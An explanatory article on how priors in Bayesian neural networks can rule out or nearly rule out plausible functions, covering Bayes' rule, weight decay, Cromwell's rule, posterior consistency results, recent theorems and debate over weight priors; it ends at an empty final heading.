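# Choosing priors for neural networks so that plausible hypotheses are not ruled out

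## What is a prior in a neural network model, and how can it exclude a hypothesis?

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, whereas an ordinary network has a single value for each weight after training. The Bayesian network starts from a prior, a distribution expressing the designer's beliefs before seeing any data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give a posterior, and the network makes predictions by averaging over it. David MacKay and Radford Neal developed much of this approach in the early 1990s. The spread of the posterior shows how uncertain the model should be, which is part of the approach's appeal.

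The prior also limits what the model can learn. A hypothesis is a candidate for the true function from inputs to outputs, such as from the features of a molecule to the chance that it produces some biological response. If the prior rules out the true function, the model cannot learn it from any amount of data, and if the prior makes it extremely improbable, the available data may not be enough. Either can happen unintentionally, because the prior is defined over the weights, and people rarely have beliefs about weights.

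### Bayes' rule and prediction by averaging

Write w for the unknown quantities in a model and D for the data. Bayes' rule is then

P(w | D) = P(w) × P(D | w) / P(D)

Here P(w) is the prior and P(w | D) the posterior. The likelihood, P(D | w), is the probability of the observed data if w is the true setting. The denominator P(D), known as the marginal likelihood, is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and dividing by it makes the posterior add up to one. To predict an output y for a new input x, the model averages over every setting of w, weighted by its posterior probability:

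P(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, w) P(w | D) dw

*Bayesian Methods for Machine Learning*, a conference tutorial (Neal, 2004), illustrates the rule with a small example. Points in a plane fall into two classes, and the modeller believes that some straight line separates the classes perfectly. The prior allows lines of any orientation, at any distance up to three from the origin. The likelihood of a line is one if it classifies every data point correctly and zero otherwise. Neal drew 10,000 lines from this prior and found that 450 of them fitted all seven data points. Those 450 lines are a sample from the posterior. The probability that a new point belongs to the first class is the share of the 450 that put it on that side, so the prediction is more certain where more of the lines agree. The marginal likelihood is about 450/10,000, or 0.045.

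### A prior on weights is a prior on functions

A neural network replaces the straight line with something far more flexible. With one layer of N hidden units and a single output, it computes

f(x) = b + Σⱼ vⱼ tanh(aⱼ + Σᵢ uᵢⱼ xᵢ)

Each hidden unit j takes a weighted sum of the inputs xᵢ, adds an offset aⱼ, and passes the result through tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. The output f(x) is the sum of the hidden units' values, weighted by vⱼ, plus an offset b. In regression, we usually assume that each observed y equals f(x) plus Gaussian noise with variance σ², which gives the likelihood.

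The unknowns are now all the u, v, a and b, and the designer must put a prior on them. Neal acknowledged in the abstract of his doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, that such a prior "has no obvious relation to our prior knowledge". Most practitioners settle for the simplest option, an independent Gaussian with mean zero for every weight. Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026) write in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* that this is still the standard in many applications, and that people often skip specifying a prior out of convenience.

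A neural network model has a prior even if nobody chooses it carefully. Each random draw of all the weights gives a network that computes one function, so repeated draws give a distribution over functions. Neal remarks in the tutorial that this is the distribution "that really matters", since the data bear only on the network's outputs.

In a network with one hidden layer, the translation from weights to functions can be partly understood. Lecture slides by Neal (2012), *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining*, show curves sampled from a network of 100 hidden units under different settings. The standard deviation of the input weights u controls how wiggly the curves are, and that of the hidden offsets a controls the range of inputs over which the wiggles occur. The standard deviation of v sets the vertical scale, and that of b sets how far the whole curve may shift up or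 down. People may well have a view about how wiggly a curve should be even if they have none about an individual weight such as u₃₇.

### Weight decay is a Gaussian prior

Readers who know only ordinary training have met such a prior already. A common recipe is to minimise the prediction error plus a penalty, called weight decay, proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Suppose that every weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ. Taking the negative logarithm of Bayes' rule gives

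−log P(w | D) = (1/2σ²) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + (1/2τ²) Σₖ wₖ² + constant

The first sum is the squared error and the second is weight decay. Minimising the total gives the most probable weights under the posterior. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) gives the strength of the penalty as λ = 1/(2τ²), so a prior with τ = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.5 and a prior ten times wider to λ = 0.005. Strong weight decay therefore corresponds to a narrow prior, and turning it off amounts to letting τ grow without limit. The same correspondence holds for classification, where the error term is the cross-entropy. Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023) note in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* that replacing the Gaussian with a Laplace distribution gives a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

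Ordinary training keeps only the single best setting of the weights. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe it as Bayesian inference with the whole posterior placed on one point. Wolpert, in *Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights*, showed that the most probable weights do not in general give the most probable function. In some regions of weight space, large changes to the weights barely alter the function, so many settings give nearly the same function and together make it more probable than any one of them would suggest. Qiu and colleagues point out that one can even rewrite a model so that any chosen setting of its parameters is the most probable. Averaging over the posterior avoids this problem because, as Wolpert notes, the average is the same whether one computes it over weights or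 over functions.

Exact averaging is infeasible for a network of any substantial size, so practitioners approximate it. Markov chain Monte Carlo proposes changes to the weights and accepts or rejects each one according to how it alters the posterior probability. In the limit of a long run, it visits weight settings exactly in proportion to that probability, but it is slow. In a trial reported in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Neal, 2022), 500 iterations for an image classifier with 239,370 parameters took 11 days on one graphics card. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, often Gaussians, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. It can be much faster, though Neal doubts that such a simple distribution captures the true posterior well.

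### Three ways to exclude a function

Both methods aim at the posterior that the prior and the data define, so neither is designed to recover a function that the prior has shut out. A function can be shut out in three ways. (One technical point first: with continuous weights, any single exact function has probability zero, just as any exact height does. "Zero probability" therefore refers to a function together with its near neighbours, and the support of a prior is the set of functions that it can approach with probability above zero.)

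The model may be unable to represent the function at all. Wilson and Izmailov give the example of a straight-line model, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x, which cannot produce a quadratic curve whatever prior its two coefficients have. If the true function is curved, the posterior still narrows around a wrong answer as data accumulate, and the model becomes more confident in that answer. A network with very few hidden units has a milder form of the same defect because, as Neal observes, the real function is seldom a sum of a few tanh curves.

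A prior can also exclude a function that the model can represent, by giving it zero probability. In Neal's example of the separating line, the formula allows a line at distance four from the origin, but the prior only covers distances up to three. A uniform prior on a bounded interval can exclude functions in this way, but a Gaussian prior on the weights never does, since a Gaussian has some density everywhere.

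Cromwell's rule advises keeping probabilities of zero and one for statements that are logically false or true. Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. If the prior P(w) is zero, the posterior is also zero whatever the data, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. Suppose a stranger owns two fair coins and one with heads on both sides, picks one, and tosses three heads in a row. An observer who started by giving each coin a probability of one third now gives the two-headed coin 80%, but an observer who was certain that the stranger would pick a fair coin still gives it zero, and would do so even after a thousand heads.

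The rule also applies to likelihoods. A single mislabelled point would eliminate the true line from Neal's model, because the model assigns probability zero to a misclassified point. Neal calls the model "rather dogmatic" for this reason and suggests replacing its probabilities of zero and one with ε and 1 − ε, where ε is a small number that may be unknown.

A prior can satisfy Cromwell's rule and still nearly exclude a hypothesis, by giving it a probability above zero but too small for the available data to raise to a noticeable level. Take a network with one input and one hidden unit, f(x) = b + v tanh(a + ux). Since tanh runs from −1 to +1, the total rise or fall of the curve is 2|v|, and a change of 20 or more needs an output weight of at least 10 in size. If v has a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1, the probability of that is about 1.5 × 10⁻²³. With a standard deviation of 4,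 the value Neal used in the 2012 lecture for a network with a single hidden unit, it is about 1 in 80. Both priors satisfy Cromwell's rule, but for most practical purposes the first rules out functions that are only unusual under the second. The amount of data needed to overcome the first prior can be calculated, and it is sometimes more than is available.

Near-exclusion is probably the most worrying form in practice, because it is harder to notice. A designer who picks a straight-line model or a bounded prior can see the restriction in the formula. A standard deviation of 1 doesn't look like a strong claim about the world, and people choose round numbers like this when they would rather not think about the prior.

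### Neal's criterion and why it is hard to meet

In the 2004 tutorial, Neal set two conditions for a good prior. It must not give "zero or tiny probability" to anything that could really be true, and it must not waste probability on every far-fetched alternative. The second condition rules out the obvious remedy of making every prior very wide.

The two demands conflict because the total probability is always one, so assigning more to strange functions leaves less for sensible ones. If a designer tries to be open-minded by raising the standard deviation of v in the one-unit network from 4 to 1,000, changes of more than 20 go from being rare to having over 99% of the probability. The real change may well be below 20, and the new prior nearly excludes that whole range by assigning it less than 1%.

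The line example works the same way. Neal notes that allowing lines up to a distance of 10 from the origin, instead of 3, would lower the marginal likelihood. If none of the added lines fitted the data, it would fall from 0.045 to about 0.0135, because 70% of the prior probability would now be on those lines. Wilson and Izmailov make the general point with an example from image recognition. A very large, fully connected network can represent almost any labelling of a set of images, but its prior may spread probability so evenly across labellings that the posterior is slow to settle on a good answer, even when the network can represent the true labelling.

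*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues for keeping every function possible while making some much more probable than others, instead of restricting the model to a smaller set of functions. The usual argument for a restriction, which Wilson acknowledges, is that the data then have fewer hypotheses to eliminate, so the model learns faster if the restriction is correct. Wilson's running example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty on each coefficient that increases with the power of x. In Bayesian terms, the coefficients on higher powers have narrower priors. In experiments on three regression problems of differing complexity, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial at every size of training set. A prior that treats all the coefficients alike does not have this effect.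 Wilson observes that a high-order polynomial with the same Gaussian prior on every coefficient is unlikely to generate realistic data.

In these toy problems, the coefficients are easy to rank because we know which ones make a polynomial bend more sharply. A weight in a neural network has no such fixed role, because its effect on the function depends on all the other weights. Neal warns that a prior may have to model dependencies between parameters to avoid being too spread out, and that the effort "can easily get out of hand". The functions that a weight prior implies also depend on the architecture, so a designer can't choose one prior and reuse it everywhere. According to *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020), a fixed Gaussian that works without trouble in one network can cause problems in another, especially a deeper one. Neal's criterion concerns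 functions, but the designer mostly sets the widths of distributions over weights. The designer therefore has to work out how each setting affects the functions, and adjust it until the plausible ones have a fair share of the probability.

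## Can more data correct a prior that gave the truth too little probability?

Data can often correct a prior that gave the truth too little probability, as long as that probability was above zero. How much data this takes depends on how small the probability was and how clearly each observation distinguishes the truth from the alternatives. In models with infinitely many parameters, however, a prior can give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth and still lead to a wrong answer, no matter how much data arrives.

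### The arithmetic of recovery

Suppose that there are only two hypotheses, the truth and one rival. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule becomes

log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σᵢ log [P(yᵢ | truth) / P(yᵢ | rival)]

Each observation adds one term to the sum. A misleading observation adds a negative term, but the average term is positive if the truth generates the data. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the truth and the rival, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. In regression with Gaussian noise, two functions whose predictions differ everywhere by 0.45 noise standard deviations are about 0.1 nats apart.

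If each observation adds an average of 0.1 nats of evidence for the truth, a truth with a prior probability of one in a million starts 13.8 nats below even odds and needs about 138 observations to reach them. With a prior probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, it needs about 2,300. The narrow prior in the one-unit network gave large output weights a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻²³, which would take about 530 observations to overcome. No amount of data can raise a prior probability of zero, because its logarithm is minus infinity.

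These numbers are fairly encouraging but optimistic, because a continuous model contains far more than one rival to the truth. Many values between those the prior favours and the true value predict almost the same data as the truth. The posterior moves through them gradually, and with limited data it may still be well short of the truth.

### Thin tails and thick tails

For example, an unknown number θ might have a standard Gaussian prior but a true value of 10. Each observation equals θ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. After one observation at 10, the posterior has mean 5 and standard deviation 0.71. Its central 95% interval runs from 3.6 to 6.4, which excludes both the prior mean and the observed value. The posterior's width doesn't show that the prior and the data conflict, because in this model it depends only on the number of observations and would be the same if the observation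 had been 0.

After n observations averaging 10, the posterior mean is 10n/(n + 1) and the standard deviation is 1/√(n + 1). The truth does not come within two posterior standard deviations of the mean until n = 24, when the mean is 9.6 and the standard deviation is 0.2.

A Cauchy distribution also has a single central peak, but its tails are much thicker. A standard Cauchy gives values beyond ±10 a probability of about 6%. With this prior, the posterior mode after one observation at 10 is near 9.8. The mode solves 10 − θ = 2θ/(1 + θ²), where the right-hand side is the pull towards zero, which weakens as θ grows beyond 1. The Gaussian prior pulls an observation y back by y/2, so its pull is strongest where the prior was most wrong. Some designers put heavy-tailed priors on network weights for this reason.

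### Schwartz's condition

Statisticians call a posterior consistent if, as data accumulate, all of its probability moves into any neighbourhood of the truth, however small. Joseph Doob proved in the late 1940s that, under mild conditions, the posterior is consistent for every truth outside some set to which the prior gives probability zero. Kleijn (2016) explains in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* that this set can be very large when the model has infinitely many unknowns. A designer who worries about having excluded the truth is worried that the truth lies in this set.

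Lorraine Schwartz showed in 1965 that, when observations are independent draws from the same distribution, the posterior is consistent at a particular truth if two conditions hold. First, for every δ above zero, the prior gives positive probability to the set of candidates whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is below δ. Second, some statistical test can tell the truth from everything outside a neighbourhood of it, with error rates that fall to zero as data accumulate.

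The log-likelihood of a candidate within δ of the truth drops below the truth's by less than δ nats per observation on average, and the second requirement ensures that it drops at some faster rate for distant candidates. The gap between nearby and distant candidates therefore grows in proportion to the number of observations, while the prior's disadvantage stays fixed. With enough data, the nearby candidates end up with most of the posterior probability as long as their prior probability was above zero. The theorem holds equally for a prior probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and one of a half.

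In regression with Gaussian noise of known variance σ², the divergence between the true function f and a candidate g is the average of (f(x) − g(x))²/(2σ²) over the inputs. The first requirement is then equivalent to f being in the support of the prior, with distance measured by average squared error. In other settings, the two conditions may not be equivalent. The first requirement also isn't necessary for consistency. Kleijn gives an example, involving a density on an interval of unknown location, where no prior can satisfy the requirement but the posterior is still consistent.

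### Priors that never find the truth

When an observation has only finitely many possible outcomes, like the roll of a die, the posterior always converges to the truth as data accumulate, provided the prior does not exclude it. Diaconis and Freedman (1986) note in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* that this guarantee fails for a die with infinitely many faces.

A construction that Freedman published in 1965 shows why more data can fail to correct a prior. The data are positive integers, and the true distribution gives every integer some probability. The prior puts half its probability on a single wrong distribution, Q, which also gives every integer some probability, and spreads the other half over distributions that each leave out at least one integer. The missing integer can be very large and rare, so some of these distributions are arbitrarily close to the truth, and the truth is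 in the prior's support. But the missing integer eventually appears in the data, and the distribution that left it out drops to a likelihood of zero. If the designer spreads the second half in a suitable way, the data eliminate all of it and the posterior settles on Q. Schwartz's condition fails here because all the nearby distributions have infinite divergence from the truth.

Diaconis and Freedman summarise the Bayesian reaction to such examples as "Oh, nobody would ever use a prior like that". They replied with priors that practising Bayesians had proposed. In one case, each measurement is an unknown location, with a standard Gaussian prior, plus an error. The prior on the error distribution is a Dirichlet process, a distribution over distributions, centred on a Cauchy and restricted to symmetric shapes. For some true error distributions with three peaks, the posterior mean settles at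 a fixed distance from the true location, on either side with about equal probability. The sample mean or median would have found the right value. Although the model looks flexible, it behaves almost as if the designer had assumed Cauchy errors. The estimate does converge to the true location when the error density rises to a single peak and then falls.

In a more recent example, the true distribution does not have to be unusual. *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) describes a mistake that Linero had come across as a reviewer. An analyst wanted to express ignorance about how much to trust a prior guess, the distribution H. The prior on the true distribution is a Dirichlet process centred on H. The guess counts as much as α observations, so after n observations the estimate gives weight n/(α + n) to the data and the rest to H. The analyst puts a prior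 on α and infers it from the data.

Draws from a Dirichlet process are discrete, so the model expects repeated values in the data unless α is large. Continuous data never repeat, and the model takes this as evidence for a larger and larger α. The tail of the prior on α decides what happens next:

| Prior on α | Most probable α after n observations | Where the posterior ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal | Grows like √n | The truth |
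| Exponential | Grows like n | A mixture of the truth and H |
| Half-Cauchy | Grows like n²/4 | H, whatever the data |

With an exponential prior of rate 1, Linero's formula gives a final mixture of about 68% truth and 32% guess. The half-Cauchy is the worst choice here, although a Cauchy prior was the better choice for the single unknown number. A thick tail helps only if the data ought to be able to move the estimate to the values in that tail.

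Regression can go wrong too. In *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, Diaconis and Freedman consider yes-or-no responses that may depend on a long string of binary features. Under theory k, which has prior weight wₖ, only the first k features matter, and each of their 2ᵏ combinations has its own unknown chance of a yes, with a uniform prior. Suppose the features are irrelevant and every response is a fair coin toss, so theory 0 is true. With 2ⁿ subjects, one for each combination of the first n features, theory n gives each subject a separate coin of unknown bias. A single toss of such a coin is as likely to be a yes as a no, so theory n gives the data the same probability as the true fair coin does. Theory 0 spreads its probability over all the biases that one shared coin might have, so it gives the data a probability lower by a factor of roughly 2^(n/2).

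Only the prior weights can make up for this. Suppose there are about a million subjects (n = 20) and half of them respond yes. With weights of 1/(k + 1)², the theories from 20 upwards are together about 40 times as probable as the true one, and the gap widens with more data. With weights of 1/2ᵏ, the true theory is about 640 times as probable as those theories combined. Both sets of weights look like reasonable ways to favour simplicity. The same paper shows that the problem disappears for responses with Gaussian noise if the unknown values have standard Gaussian priors. If they instead have flat priors, which spread evenly over the whole number line, the posterior is inconsistent for every true function, even when the weights fall as fast as 1/2ᵏ.

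### When the truth is outside the model

These failures do not directly affect a network of fixed size, because it has finitely many weights. They matter when the designer lets the size grow or puts a prior on it. The more common problem with a fixed-size network is that no setting of its weights gives the true function exactly.

*Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* (Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas, 2025) explains that when the model does not contain the truth, the posterior concentrates on the members of the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. In regression with Gaussian noise, these are the functions with the smallest average squared error. For example, if the true function is x² and the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, a straight-line model settles on the flat line at 1/3, and its prediction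 at x = 1 stays wrong by 2/3 however much data is added. Checking the model against the data may reveal the problem. A large network may contain a function so close to the truth that the difference hardly matters.

Mildner and colleagues also study a method that can recover hypotheses the prior rules out. Bayes' rule is equivalent to choosing the distribution over hypotheses that minimises the expected negative log-likelihood plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. This divergence is infinite for any distribution that puts probability where the prior has none, so a hypothesis with zero prior probability can never gain any. They replace it with a divergence that has an upper limit, such as total variation. The likelihood term then keeps growing with more data while the penalty stays bounded, and they prove that the result concentrates near the best hypotheses whatever the prior.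 This requires the family of distributions being searched to include, at least as a limit, distributions concentrated on a single hypothesis. The result is no longer a Bayesian posterior, and a designer with good reasons for the prior may not want to limit its influence in this way.

### Theorems for Bayesian neural networks

Until recently, theorems on how fast a Bayesian neural network learns relied on priors that set many weights to zero or have very heavy tails, so they did not cover the independent Gaussian prior that most people use. Kong and Kim (2024), in *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors*, proved one that does. Their main assumption is that, on any bounded interval, the prior density of each weight stays above some positive constant that does not depend on the size of the network. Gaussian, Laplace and most hierarchical priors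 satisfy this assumption. A uniform prior on [−1, 1] violates it because it gives no probability to weights outside that interval.

The true function must be bounded and have smoothness β, roughly the number of derivatives it has. With d inputs and n observations, the posterior then concentrates around the truth at the rate n^(−β/(2β+d)), up to a logarithmic factor. No method can improve on this rate by more than that factor across all functions of that smoothness. To prove that the posterior reaches this rate, Kong and Kim had to show that a network whose weights stay within a fixed bound can approximate the truth well. A Gaussian prior then gives functions within an error of ε of the truth enough probability, which is at least about exp(−nε²). In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the truth may start nε² nats behind, or ε² nats per observation.

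The rate can be very slow. For β = 2, halving the error takes about 6 times as much data with one input variable and 128 times as much with ten. Kong and Kim prove a faster rate for functions built from simpler pieces that each depend on only a few variables. Image data may be closer to this case.

Kong and Kim's theorem applies to the exact posterior for a sequence of networks whose depth and width grow with n and whose outputs are clipped to a known range. The right width depends on β, which nobody knows in practice. A prior on the width removes this dependence, but Kong and Kim acknowledge that it makes computing the posterior a serious challenge. They also leave open whether the posterior's spread reliably measures its error.

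The rate leaves out constants, which is probably the biggest omission for anyone with a finite data set. Gaussian priors with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 both satisfy the assumption and have the same rate. But in the example with a true value of 10, bringing the truth within two posterior standard deviations of the posterior mean takes 24 observations with the first prior and 249,900 with the second.

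*Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Coulson and Wells, 2026) proves results for networks of any fixed size, without assuming that the amount of data grows. It considers the Gaussian example in p dimensions, where the task is to estimate an unknown vector θ from one noisy observation y. The prior for θ is the distribution of a network's outputs at a single fixed input. The network has Gaussian weights with fixed scales and ReLU hidden units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. An estimate is minimax if its worst expected squared error over all θ is as low as possible. Here the lowest possible value is p, and ignoring the prior and reporting y itself achieves it.

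The posterior mean under the network prior is not minimax at any depth or width, because the prior's tails are too thin. Coulson and Wells derive bounds implying that, with L layers of weights, the pull on an observation at a large distance r from zero is at least of the order of r^(2/L − 1). With one layer, this grows in proportion to r, as it did for the Gaussian prior. Extra layers reduce the pull at large distances, but it never falls as fast as 1/r, as their criterion requires. They fix this by treating the overall variance of the outputs as unknown and giving it a particular heavy-tailed prior. For p of at least 5, the resulting estimate is minimax and admissible, meaning that no other estimate does at least as well for every θ and better for some.

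In simulations with p = 5, the fixed-scale network's error rose noticeably above 5 for large θ, while the repaired version's levelled off at about 5. At p = 50 and p = 100, the excess was much smaller relative to p. The network has only one input here, so the results concern the size of its outputs, not how well it learns the shape of a function. The worst case is also a demanding standard, and the fixed-scale network did better than reporting y when θ was near zero. Coulson and Wells also tried the horseshoe, a heavy-tailed prior that suits vectors with mostly zero entries. It could beat their prior on such vectors, but when all 100 entries were non-zero, its error reached about 130, against a minimax value of 100.

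## Why do the designer's own beliefs matter less when a model has many parameters?

On the subjective view of probability, a prior records a person's beliefs. That person should be willing to bet at the odds it implies, and people with different beliefs can reasonably start from different priors. This works well for a model with one or two unknowns that mean something in the outside world. But a neural network may have millions of unknowns that mean nothing on their own, so the designer has few beliefs about them to record. The prior still matters, in some ways more than in a small model, so some statisticians treat it as an engineering assumption that the designer chooses for its consequences and then tests.

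### Beliefs about a single quantity

*The prior can often only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) reanalyses a claim by Kanazawa that beautiful parents have more daughters. In a survey with a sample of about 3,000, the share of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive parents than among the rest, with a standard error of 3.3 points. The unknown quantity is the difference in the whole population, and we have plenty of outside evidence about differences of this kind. About 48.5% of babies are girls almost everywhere, and the share differs by only about half a point between black and white Americans.

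The answer depends almost entirely on whether the prior includes this evidence:

| Prior on the difference, in percentage points | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Probability that beautiful parents have more girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8 | 3.3 | 99.2% |
| Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | About 64% |
| Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.1 | About 53% |

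The uniform prior treats a gap of 8 points as being as likely as a gap of zero, which contradicts nearly everything we know about births, even though this prior looks the most open-minded. A prior based on informed opinion avoids this problem, and anyone who thinks a standard deviation of 0.1 is too narrow can argue the point with evidence about births.

### Beliefs about thousands of weights

Nobody has evidence of this kind about the weights of a neural network. Neal wrote in his 1995 thesis that people who use these networks could hardly claim "with a straight face" that their priors express their beliefs.

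Designers struggle to form useful beliefs about individual weights partly because a single weight has no meaning of its own. If we swap two hidden units, along with all their weights, the network computes the same function. The function also stays the same if we reverse the sign of a tanh unit's offset and of every weight into and out of it. A network with 100 such units therefore has about 10¹⁸⁸ equivalent settings for each function, and a particular weight u₃₇ may be large in one of them and small in another. A belief about u₃₇ would mostly depend on how the units were numbered. According to *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, it is unclear whether the usual independent Gaussian priors reflect our true beliefs about weights.

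*The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2019) argues that a vague prior on the weights often describes our beliefs reasonably well, because we rarely prefer one setting to another. This seems right for any one weight, but such a prior can easily contradict the designer's opinions about the function the network computes.

The functions drawn from a prior also depend on the architecture and the scale of the weights, whatever the designer believes. Suppose a designer expects most cases in a yes-or-no problem to be hard to call, and gives every output weight a standard Gaussian prior because this looks moderate. The network converts its output f into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), so an output beyond ±2.94 gives one answer a probability above 95%. If the hidden units have values near ±1, and we ignore the output offset, the output has a standard deviation of about √N, where N is the number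 of hidden units. With one hidden unit, only 0.3% of networks drawn from the prior give an output that extreme for a given case. With 100 hidden units, 77% do, and with 10,000, 98% do. The designer still expects most cases to be hard to call, but at the largest size the prior gives nearly all its weight to networks that assign one answer a probability above 95%.

A designer who notices this can correct it by making the output weights smaller as the network gets wider, so the problem is less fundamental than the lack of meaning in single weights. But nobody can tell from the designer's intentions whether the designer made the correction properly.

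Finally, many designers treat the typical size of the weights as an unknown hyperparameter, give it its own prior, and learn it from the data along with the weights. If 10,000 weights shared one unknown standard deviation and we could observe them directly, we could estimate it to within about 0.7%, so two designers whose guesses differed by a factor of three would end up with almost the same answer. The data constrain real weights only indirectly, which makes the estimate less precise, but it may still outweigh a designer's vague prior belief. *Position* (2024), a paper that argues for Bayesian methods in large-scale AI, lists less manual hyperparameter tuning as one of their advantages.

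This argument only covers hyperparameters that the data can determine. Gelman and colleagues give an example with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. One hyperparameter, the variance, sets how far the curve typically strays from zero, and another, the range, sets how far apart two inputs must be before their values become almost unrelated. Even unlimited observations from a fixed interval cannot distinguish a large variance with a long range from a small variance with a short range, so the prior on the range still affects the estimate of the variance. Linero's example of the Dirichlet process is more extreme, since the tail of the prior on one hyperparameter determined whether the model found the truth. A designer should probably check that the data determine a hyperparameter before deciding that its prior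 is harmless.

### A loose prior on each weight can be rigid in aggregate

The form of the prior can matter more in a large model, even though the designer's opinions matter less, because the data leave so much undetermined. In a linear model with 10,000 coefficients and 500 observations, the data constrain at most 500 directions in the space of coefficients. With independent standard Gaussian priors, the posterior along the other 9,500 directions is the same as the prior. Predictions for new inputs generally depend on some of those directions, and therefore partly on the prior.

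It is also hard to see what a prior on many weights assumes by looking at them one at a time. Suppose that a network has 10,000 weights with independent standard Gaussian priors. Each weight will usually be between −2 and 2, and values close to zero are common. Now consider the overall length of the list of weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares:

‖w‖² = w₁² + w₂² + … + w₁₀₀₀₀²

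Each squared weight has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum over all 10,000 weights has mean 10,000 and standard deviation √20,000, or about 141. The length of the weight vector is the square root of this sum, so it is close to 100. A small change in the sum changes the length by about 1/200 as much, which gives the length a standard deviation of about 0.7. More than 99% of draws have a length between 98 and 102, and fewer than one in a trillion have a length below 95. The point with the highest probability density, where every weight is zero, is therefore about 100 away from a typical draw.

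Fortuin (2021), in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, counts the standard Gaussian as a vague prior. That description fits each weight separately but is misleading for a network's 10,000 weights together. Suppose the best weights have a typical size of 0.5. None would look unusual alone, but the vector of all the weights would have length 50, and the prior probability of a length of 50 or less is about 10⁻¹³⁸⁴. If each observation added 0.1 nats of evidence, overcoming this would take about 32,000 observations.

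That calculation concerns weights, and applying it directly to functions would exaggerate the problem, because other weight settings with a length near 100 may well compute nearly the same function. A designer can also loosen the prior by treating the weights' shared standard deviation as unknown. If it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 3, the length could be anywhere from about 30 to 300. The prior on each weight would look only slightly different, but the prior on the whole network would be far less restrictive. Gelman and colleagues conclude from a similar regression example that designers must examine how the parameters behave jointly.

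Matthew Hoffman, who worked on a very large attempt to sample the posteriors of image classifiers, describes a similar picture in a forum thread, *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?* (HMC is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo). He compares the posterior of a large network to a shell of finely veined marble. The shell is the thin region that contains nearly all draws from the prior, and the veins are the weight settings that classify almost every training example correctly. If this is right, each weight should have about the same mean and variance under the posterior as under the prior. Hoffman recalls that this was roughly true in the middle layers, while the weights near the top and bottom had somewhat heavier tails. The network can thus learn a great deal about images from data that reveal almost nothing about any particular weight. Hoffman isn't sure that anyone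 has drawn an unbiased sample from such a posterior, so the picture is partly conjecture.

### Gelada and Buckman's criticism

If the prior has so much influence and nobody believes in it, a Bayesian neural network's uncertainty estimates may not be worth much. Carles Gelada and Jacob Buckman argued in a blog post that these estimates are only as good as the network's prior over functions.

The argument starts from the fact that large networks can fit almost any set of labels, including wrong ones. Training a network on the real data plus some deliberately mislabelled examples could therefore produce a function that fits all the real data but gives wrong answers elsewhere. The true function also fits all the real data, so both have a likelihood of one, and Bayes' rule leaves the ratio between their probabilities unchanged. If the prior gave them similar probabilities, the posterior does too,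 and the model's predictions for new inputs stay uncertain however much data it has. For example, suppose there are ten possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no label, and the prior makes all 1,024 labellings equally probable. After nine inputs have been labelled, two labellings remain, each with a probability of one half.

Gelada and Buckman suspected that ordinary Gaussian priors on weights have this defect. Training barely moves the weights of a large network from their random starting values, whether the labels are right or wrong. So good and bad settings of the weights are close together, and a Gaussian gives nearby points similar density. They called this part of the argument "pure speculation". They also suggested that Bayesian networks might work in practice only because approximate inference doesn't find the true posterior.

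Wilson's 2019 note grew out of a response to the Twitter discussion in which Gelada had made the criticism before the blog post appeared. Wilson agrees that the prior over functions is the one that matters. A vague prior placed directly on functions would be disastrous, because the value at each input would be unrelated to the values nearby. A vague prior on weights still produces structured functions because of the network's architecture. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same small filters across a whole image, so even with random weights it treats a pattern similarly wherever it appears. Wilson also asks what the alternative is, since networks trained in the ordinary way are often overconfident.

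Wilson's reply leaves open whether the structure is strong enough to favour functions that generalise, but Wilson and Izmailov found some evidence that it is. Their Bayesian networks could fit images with noisy labels, but the marginal likelihood was much higher for the noise-free data. A prior that favoured sensible labellings no more than senseless ones would not produce this gap. In their speculation, Gelada and Buckman probably overlook Wolpert's point that the most probable weights need not give the most probable function. Wilson and Izmailov argue that solutions in large, flat regions tend to generalise better, and these regions dominate the average even if the density is higher elsewhere.

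This is a good answer to the claim that standard priors are indifferent, but it doesn't show that the uncertainty is accurate. A prior can favour the true labels and still lead to a model that is wrong 30% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Gelada and Buckman are right to ask advocates of Bayesian networks for evidence that their priors are good.

### Priors as testable assumptions

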